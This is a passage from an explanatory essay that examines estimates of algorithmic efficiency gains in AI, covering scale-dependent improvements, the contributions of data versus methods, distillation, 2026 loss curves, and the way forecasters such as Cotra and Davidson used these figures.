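Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and t is time in years. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training tokens. The factors with t represent algorithmic progress. One year of progress lowers the last term as much as multiplying the number of training tokens by e^(h/β) would. The estimated pace therefore depends on the ratio of a time coefficient to a scale coefficient, as it did for images.

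The comparison holds loss constant on a few standard text datasets. Hernandez and Brown retrained the networks they compared, but Ho and colleagues relied on published results from teams with different data, budgets and skill.

### Did better teams choose different budgets?

The formula assumes that all models from the same year have equally good algorithms. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Parker Whitfill objects that this means no company could have better methods than another. Companies also base their budgets partly on how well their methods do in small experiments. The unrecorded quality of a team's algorithms may therefore be correlated with how much text and compute the team uses. If so, the fit attributes some of the effect of one to the other.

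The error could make the estimate of progress too low or too high. If the teams with the best methods also train on the most text, the fit counts part of the benefit of their methods as a benefit of more text, and the estimate is too low. But a company with much better methods may be able to lead the market with a modest dataset and have no reason to enlarge it. In that case text looks less useful than it is, and the estimate is too high.

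One comparison suggests that the estimated pace is too fast. In experiments that varied the amount of text while keeping the algorithm fixed, β was about 0.37, but in Ho and colleagues' fit it was about 0.04. Because the pace is calculated as h/β, Whitfill's first guess is that it is about nine times too fast. Correcting the whole estimate by that factor would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years. Whitfill stresses that the two results could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the sizes of the models in their data.

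Whitfill also simulated losses for the real dates and dataset sizes, setting the true pace of progress at 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% a year when algorithm quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much algorithm quality varies between teams, which nobody knows. As a remedy, he suggests experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithms.

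### What experiments can account for

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran experiments of roughly this kind for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They measured compute-equivalent gains. If a new method needs 10 units of compute to match what an older reference algorithm does with 50, its compute-equivalent gain is 5.

They took a small modern Transformer and replaced its components one at a time with older ones, including the optimiser, the normalisation and the method of tracking word order. Most of the changes made less than a factor of 2 difference. The separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the measured combined gain was only 7.9-fold. This confirms that gains from separate techniques don't simply multiply in small language models, as Hernandez and Brown suspected for images.

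Gundlach and colleagues then included rough estimates from other research for changes they hadn't tested: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3-fold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. These bring the total to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' estimate for 2012 to 2023 is about 22,000-fold, 290 times as much.

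Gundlach's team found a likely explanation when they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew, so their advantage widened, to about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels according to the fitted curves. The switch to Transformers is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. Together, the newer Transformer components gave about the same proportional gain at every size tested.

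Another scale-dependent improvement corrected how developers split additional compute between more weights and more training text. Advice from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, favoured weights too heavily. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" research found that the number of weights and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Following the 2020 advice wasted little compute in small models and much more in large ones.

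Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2023 gives these gains:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers with Kaplan scaling | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The result is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues think that better data, better tokenizers, many small untested innovations or errors in their own curves could explain the difference.

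They also compare the estimates as annual rates, 2.1-fold against 2.83-fold, but these rates seem to cover different periods. Growth of 2.1-fold a year takes about 11 years to reach 3,360-fold, while growth of 2.83-fold a year reaches 22,000-fold in 9.6 years. Over the same 11 years, 22,000-fold would be about 2.5-fold a year.

### Growth of 63% a year, or none at all

Scale-dependent improvements create a problem that more careful measurement can't remove. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in how much compute goes into training them. Suppose that this compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models, and that the first model has a 100-fold advantage over LSTMs (an invented number). Dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, are the other reference algorithm:

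| Year | Compute | Gain over LSTMs | Gain over dense Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 | 4.1 | 163-fold | 2-fold |
| 3 | 17 | 266-fold | 2-fold |
| 4 | 69 | 433-fold | 2-fold |
| 5 | 283 | 706-fold | 2-fold |

Algorithmic efficiency grows exponentially, by 63% a year, when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against dense Transformers. Both results are correct. No new algorithms are introduced over this period, so the gain over LSTMs rises only because each new model is larger, and the larger the model, the more compute an LSTM would need to match it.

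The 44-fold figure for images avoids this distortion. It also uses an old method as its reference, but it holds performance at AlexNet's level, which later networks reach with less compute. Like the AlexNet figure, measurements on small language models mostly miss improvements that help at large scale. For training runs of about 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they calculate for ten years of Moore's law.

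The exact multipliers at large scale are much less certain than the basic point about references. The experiments used Transformers with at most 29 million weights, and the fitted curves start at 10^16 operations. The 2023 level is 1.3 × 10^22 operations, more than a million times higher. If the gain over LSTMs grows by 63% whenever compute grows 4.1-fold, it grows about 2.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute and about 120-fold for a millionfold increase. If the exponent were a quarter smaller, a millionfold increase in compute would raise the gain only 36-fold.

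Tuning is also a problem here, as it was for ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might close some of the gap between the two. They give the example of SGD, a simple optimiser that people long thought was much worse than Adam for training Transformers. Later work found only a very small difference when SGD had the right settings.

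*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that the distortion is small when a company compares each year's algorithms with the previous year's. In its invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the gain seems to be 3.3-fold. If the company instead trains the 2026 algorithms with only 10^25 operations, the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10^25 to match them. The gain is then 2.5-fold, so the larger budget inflates the result only slightly.

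In Gundlach's example, a yearly comparison would also sensibly show no progress after the first year. But Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would show it. His argument also doesn't apply to estimates like Ho and colleagues', which fit a single trend to a decade of models.

### Was the eight-month figure an artefact?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) uses Gundlach's results to argue that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method. Byrnes imagines that developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only made them larger. If the Transformers' advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold by 2025, Ho and colleagues' method would in his view record an extra tenfold improvement in algorithms, or about 39% a year. Byrnes, who says he is no expert on this, guesses that improvements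 to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, add up to about tenfold.

A reader replied that this error might not affect the method, because the dataset has models of many sizes from each year after 2018, which should let the fit separate time from compute, as in the image study. The reader added that time and compute are so strongly correlated in the data that the results are very noisy. Byrnes answered that he was saying only that the procedure has odd properties and that people easily misread its result, not that anyone had made a mistake.

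Epoch AI, where Ho works, has since moved closer to this view. In its essay on the least understood driver of AI progress, it accepts that a few scale-dependent changes may account for much of the measured gain. It also warns that relaxing some of the assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

Byrnes also doubts a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithmic progress is now about 4-fold a year. That rate would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the larger cluster runs less efficiently, and engineers then restore the old efficiency. Someone who counts the repair as algorithmic progress and also counts all the new chips as extra compute counts the same gain twice. Another reader objected that Amodei was describing the current pace and hadn't claimed it held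 for seven years.

### Small models taught by large ones

Developers of language models can start from a known solution through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's output. The small model reaches a level that once required a large one, but only because the large one has already been trained. As with transfer, the size of the saving depends on whether one counts the compute used in that earlier training.

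The effect of distillation is clearest in the price of using models. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, so this rate, too, depends heavily on the task and the level chosen. Cheaper hardware and stronger competition also lower prices. According to Byrnes, a study by Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both influences by looking only at open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices, and it found a gain of about 3-fold a year.

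Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of this remaining gain. A reader objected that distillation should give small models a one-time gain when developers first adopt it, and that small models should then improve only as fast as the large ones they learn from.

Byrnes replied with an example in which Alice distils Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion weights and Bob distils the stronger Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. Bob's better teacher may make up for the smaller size, so that both models get the same scores. Bob's model takes less compute to run, and the compute needed for that level of performance can keep falling as long as the teachers improve. The reader accepted this for distillation into a model of fixed size.

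The explanation is plausible, but nobody in the exchange measured how much of the fall in prices it accounts for. If Byrnes is right, the critic's argument about hindsight applies more strongly to these prices than to the 44-fold figure, since Hernandez and Brown trained every network from scratch on the original labels. A rapid fall in the cost of matching last year's performance would then mostly reflect expensive progress at the frontier, and would give little idea of the cost of reaching a new level for the first time.

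### Better algorithms or better data?

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project gives a rough counterpart to the AlexNet measurement. It matches GPT-2, from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Karpathy puts the cost of training at $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, so the cost fell nearly 600-fold in seven years, halving about every nine months. Byrnes suggests one way to divide this up:

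| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold |
| Programs that use the chips more fully | 2.5-fold |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold |
| Better training data | 8-fold |

Without the first two, which don't change the number of operations, the saving is 40-fold over seven years, almost the same as for AlexNet. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because Byrnes offers the numbers only as an illustration. In his breakdown, better data contributes more than better algorithms, but it could not contribute to Hernandez and Brown's figure because they trained every network on the same ImageNet pictures.

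*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) had already made the general argument. An exchange in the replies to Byrnes shows how hard it is to separate the effects of methods and data. One commenter pointed out that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two families of models from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter took this as evidence of better methods. Byrnes thought the training text could explain it just as well, since Gopher's collection had about 20 times as much text from books. Under either explanation, the older model was more efficient, which supports Whitfill's point that teams differ in ways the publication date doesn't capture.

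The same commenter listed 15 recent techniques that Gundlach's team hadn't tested, all from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. A member of the team replied that their study, like that of Ho and colleagues, covers only innovations up to the first half of 2023.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the two influences separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text, then trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different text.

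At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced compute by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. That is 3.6 doublings from data and 1.9 from models, so data provided about two-thirds of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

The gains again don't multiply. Separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold, but when Patel and Han changed the text and the recipe together, efficiency grew by 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold in six years. They describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But that finding concerns scores, not compute, and comes from a smaller budget with one training run per combination, so it doesn't show that the compute savings are independent.

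Like the AlexNet figure, Patel and Han's measurement holds performance at a level that small models can reach. They warn that their models are too small to benefit from many newer designs, some of which mainly made very large training runs possible. Carefully filtering the text may also matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from lower-quality material. The share of savings due to data could therefore be quite different for frontier models.

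Patel and Han's result also depends on the choice of tests. The Pile, a varied collection that includes program code, patents and scientific papers, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. This didn't surprise them, because the tests consist of questions in ordinary English prose. Different text would probably have done better on coding tests. Some newer collections also use a program trained to pick out text that improves a model's performance. If the developers judged performance by similar tests, part of the gain may come from fitting the data to the tests, much as researchers fitted their designs to ImageNet.

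Ho and colleagues' current estimate, which Patel and Han quote, is that pre-training efficiency grows 3-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every 8 months, with an interval from 2 to 20 months. Patel and Han's figure of 1.57-fold a year and OpenAI's older figure for images, about 1.7-fold a year, are both just above the interval's lower bound of 1.5-fold.

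### Faster-falling loss in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of the loss of its base models, which have been through pre-training but not the later stages of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use this measure to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then looked at how fast the loss had fallen across 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same text from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

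Only the test text stayed the same across these models. Compute, training data and algorithms all changed from one model to the next, so the acceleration doesn't measure algorithmic efficiency. Calculating a compute saving from it would require knowing how much compute each model used and how well the older methods would have performed with the same amount.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests an explanation for the steep part of the curve that doesn't require a sudden burst of discovery. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026. It could then apply two years of accumulated research and much more compute within a few months. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks METR should have included it. If it is true, the steep part of the curve shows OpenAI catching up, and we can infer little from it about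 the pace OpenAI can sustain.

The loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models useful. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training done after pre-training and from models that reason at length before answering. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success.

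*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time, and makes the same point that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A compute saving measured at a fixed loss would therefore miss progress from reinforcement learning. Patel and Han's savings miss it too, because they also cover only pre-training.

The mismatch also exists in 2026. General capability indexes don't show the sharp break that OpenAI's loss does. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens, a difference the loss doesn't capture.

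The loss figures are also in doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens carry more information and are harder to predict, so loss per token isn't comparable across tokenizers without a correction, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI may not have made one. But a tokenizer change in 2024 couldn't by itself explain a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

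Even with perfect data, the size of a fall in loss would be hard to interpret. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 cuts total loss by 8%. But if the lowest possible loss were 0.60 (an invented value), the same fall would remove 38% of the avoidable loss. As with errors on ImageNet, progress near the minimum can look slow or fast depending on the scale, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code.

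## What did forecasters do with the figure?

Forecasters mostly used the AlexNet result to estimate future gains in algorithmic efficiency. They multiplied the expected gain by the amount of computation they thought developers could afford, then asked what a model trained with that much "effective compute" might do. This method works only if a saving measured on an old image test also applies to the largest training runs, and forecasters made very different guesses about whether it does.

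### Multiplying 300,000 by 25

Hernandez and Brown did the first such calculation themselves. OpenAI had earlier estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Over the same years, the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 25 (and by a factor of 44 with EfficientNet-b0 in 2019). Hernandez and Brown multiplied 300,000 by 25 to get a 7.5 million-fold increase in effective compute. By this estimate, matching the leading systems of 2018 with 2012 methods would have taken 7.5 million times as much compute as the largest run of 2012.

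The multiplication assumes the saving is the same at every scale and on every task. But the largest runs of the period trained programs for games and language, such as AlphaZero and OpenAI Five, and nobody had measured how much compute 2012 methods would have needed for those tasks. Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was probably too low, partly because machine translation had gained about 60-fold in three years. They accepted that some progress is specific to one field, and called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

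An error in the 25-fold figure matters fairly little here. A 300,000-fold increase in compute is about 18 doublings and a 25-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency is fewer than five, so compute accounts for about 80% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Moore's law would explain only an eightfold increase in compute over six years. The remaining factor of nearly 40,000 came from spending more and running more chips at once. Budgets can't grow that fast for long, so algorithmic progress makes up a larger share of long-range forecasts, and errors in estimating it matter more.

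Hernandez and Brown didn't predict whether the trend would continue. They pointed out that Gordon Moore proposed his law when chips had just 64 transistors, six doublings from one, and that extending it naively would have predicted smartphones. Efficiency at AlexNet's level had doubled between five and six times. The parallel is weak evidence because Moore's law is famous for having lasted, and many other trends probably stopped after six doublings and were forgotten.

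### From 2020 to 2030

Vermillion extended the trend through the 2020s and combined it with two others:

| Factor | Expected increase by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 100 to 1,000-fold |
| Spending on the largest training run | 1,000 to 10,000-fold |
| Hardware performance | 8 to 13-fold |
| All three multiplied | 800,000 to 130 million-fold |

The first row uses the 16-month doubling time, which Vermillion calculated would give a gain of about 160-fold by the end of the decade. (Ten full years would give about 180-fold.) The wider range corresponds to doubling times of 12 to 18 months, so it leaves much more room for faster progress than for slower. Vermillion pointed to faster gains in translation and games, and to sudden jumps that a new design such as the Transformer can bring.

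One of the examples, Microsoft's DeepSpeed software, doesn't count as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Microsoft said that it trained models two to seven times faster on ordinary clusters, but the speedup came from using the same chips more fully.

The post compared the total with an estimate by the writer Gwern, in an extrapolation he called "irresponsible", that GPT-3 would need 2.2 million times more compute to predict text as well as people do. That figure is well inside Vermillion's range. But if efficiency doubled only every 30 months, the algorithmic gain would be 16-fold, and the top of the range would be 2.1 million, just short of Gwern's figure. Vermillion later became less confident about algorithmic progress but left the post's estimates unchanged.

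The doubt came partly from the commenter who had separated doing known things with less compute from exploring new things more efficiently, and had guessed that progress so far was split about evenly between the two. If that means half of the doublings, efficiency at exploring new things doubles every 32 months, and the gain over ten years is about 13-fold instead of 180-fold. The commenter still expected savings on known things to reduce the compute needed for general AI very quickly once it was close. On this view, the AlexNet figure is a better guide to how fast the compute needed for an existing ability falls than to when a new ability first appears.

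### Cotra's discount

The best-known forecast to use the figure assumed much slower progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on "biological anchors" to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. She used comparisons with biology, such as the computation done by a human brain, to guess how much compute this would take with 2020 methods. She then lowered the requirement each year for better algorithms and compared it with the compute a developer could buy. Her median date was around 2050.

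*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reprints what Ajeya Cotra wrote about algorithmic progress. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's paper, but she also used Paul Christiano's reading of Katja Grace's 2013 survey, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra suspected that both sources would overestimate progress towards transformative AI, because they covered narrow tasks with clear benchmarks that many researchers "could directly optimize". Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could only reduce the compute needed for stand-ins, such as image classifiers and language models, and hope that the savings carried over. A transformative model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

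She therefore assumed that the compute requirement would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the biological comparison. She also capped the total saving at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold. The LessWrong critic made a similar argument about a month after she posted her report on the same forum, but her version included a number that others could check.

Cotra's number was a guess. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model, and that there was "massive room for judgment" about the size of the discount. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that this part of a forecast about AI in general rested on one paper about ImageNet classifiers.

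In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040. She gave no new halving time, but said she hadn't put much thought into her trend lines and that a better model would relate progress to investment in research. Her median changed for other reasons, including that she now thought automating AI research would be transformative enough, and that she had underestimated the computation a dollar could buy in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 30 months, it takes about eight years to improve by that factor.

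### Ten years of compounding

Small differences in the doubling time become very large over a decade:

| Doubling time | Source | Gain in 10 years | Time to reach 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for images | about 10,000-fold | 7.5 years |
| 16 months | OpenAI's AlexNet measurement | about 180-fold | 13 years |
| 30 months | Roughly the middle of Cotra's range | 16-fold | 25 years |

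The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than 600, although both rates are defensible given the evidence available in 2022.

A single best guess hides this. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn criticised Cotra's model as overconfident because it used fixed values for such inputs. If a forecaster thinks the three rates in the table are equally likely, the median gain is 180-fold, but the average is about 3,500-fold, almost all of it from the fastest case.

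### Was the discount a mistake?

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes Cotra's late date mainly to her assumption that algorithmic progress was about 30% a year, which it compares with a later estimate of about 200%, or a tripling each year. It argues that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target and that progress at the frontier is faster.

Other forecasting models have the same structure. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, published by Open Philanthropy, defines effective compute as software multiplied by physical compute. It treats every kind of algorithmic progress as a multiplier and assumes no new paradigm is needed. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* similarly combines investment and hardware prices, then adjusts for algorithmic progress.

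Newer inputs change the results of Davidson's model a lot. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* puts the growth of effective compute at about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the original model predicted AGI, or human-level general AI, in 2040, but updated data move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The slow algorithmic rate explains only part of this shift, because compute also grew faster than Davidson expected.

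The discount also accounts for only part of the gap between Cotra's rate of about 1.3-fold a year and the later estimate of 3-fold. Using the AlexNet rate of 1.7-fold without any discount would have closed only about 30% of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

The image data don't clearly show that AlexNet was too easy a target, although the claim is plausible. Hernandez and Brown found almost the same doubling time at ResNet-50's accuracy. The tripling comes from language models published between 2012 and 2023, so the task, the training data and the scale all differ from AlexNet's. Most of those years also came before Cotra's forecast, so the estimate is largely a new measurement of earlier progress.

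Later estimates vary widely, depending on what they count. The first four rows come from a list in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and the last from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025):

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|
| Pre-training of small language models | 1.5-fold |
| Pre-training at frontier scale | 2.5-fold |
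| Pre-training, from a trend across published models | 3-fold |
| The whole development process | 3.5-fold or 10-fold |
| Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60-fold |

The estimate from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, tracks the models that needed the least compute so far to reach a given test score. It includes training after pre-training. Like the AlexNet figure, it measures how little compute developers need to repeat an earlier result, but modern developers can also train on the output of earlier models. Even at 16-fold a year, efficiency would grow a trillion-fold in a decade, so the rate is a poor basis for long-range forecasts.

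Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, but they rest on different kinds of evidence and could agree by chance.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* comes closest to OpenAI's method by tracking how much training is needed to match an old result. It reports that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. This is much faster than the 44-fold fall over seven years in the compute needed to match AlexNet. But training time also falls when programs use chips more fully, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

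None of these estimates tests Cotra's assumption directly, because she was forecasting the compute needed to train a transformative model, and nobody knows how much that would have taken with 2020 methods. The later evidence makes her rate look too slow for language models, but it can't show whether she was wrong to expect faster improvement on narrow benchmarks than in broad abilities.

### Gains that need more compute

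All these models have trouble with methods that help only in large training runs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, Tom Cunningham and colleagues examine whether AI that helps with AI research could make its own progress keep accelerating. Their appendix compares two formulas for capability C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute:

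C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

The first is the usual assumption. In the second, min(A, T) means the smaller of the two, so better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. With invented numbers:

| A | T | Capability, first formula | Capability, second formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

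In the third row, algorithms have improved tenfold but capability hasn't changed, because compute has stayed at 100. A forecaster who measured progress while compute was growing couldn't tell the formulas apart as long as A stayed below T. If compute then stopped growing, progress would continue under the first formula but stop under the second.

Cunningham and colleagues present the second formula as an extreme case. They consider it settled that the first is wrong for recent AI, because past algorithmic progress has favoured large scale. But they think this may partly reflect incentives, since researchers short of compute have no reason to look for methods that need more of it and couldn't test them.

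In their main calculation, they nevertheless set the problem aside and treat better algorithms and more compute as interchangeable. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. Progress would then keep accelerating if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9%, based on a survey of Anthropic's engineers that they think is too optimistic.

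That conclusion depends heavily on which rate of algorithmic progress they use. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, as estimated for small models, and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would be over 40%. At 10-fold a year, the highest rate they list, the threshold would be under 8%, so the estimated 9% would be enough for progress to keep accelerating.

### What to state beside the number

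A forecaster who uses a figure for algorithmic progress should state five things with it. Here they are for OpenAI's figure and for the tripling in language models:

| | 44-fold, 2012–2019 | 3-fold a year, 2012–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Classifying ImageNet pictures | Predicting text |
| Performance level | 79.1% top-5 accuracy | A given loss on standard text datasets |
| Reference algorithm | A modern copy of AlexNet | Earlier published language models, including LSTMs |
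| Scale | AlexNet's training compute or less | Training runs that grew enormously over the period |
| Costs left out | Failed runs, experiments and architecture search | Experiments and all training after pre-training |

Anyone who applies such a figure to another task or a larger scale should say how much of the saving they expect to carry over, and why. Because Cotra did this in 2020, others could later identify which of her assumptions to dispute.
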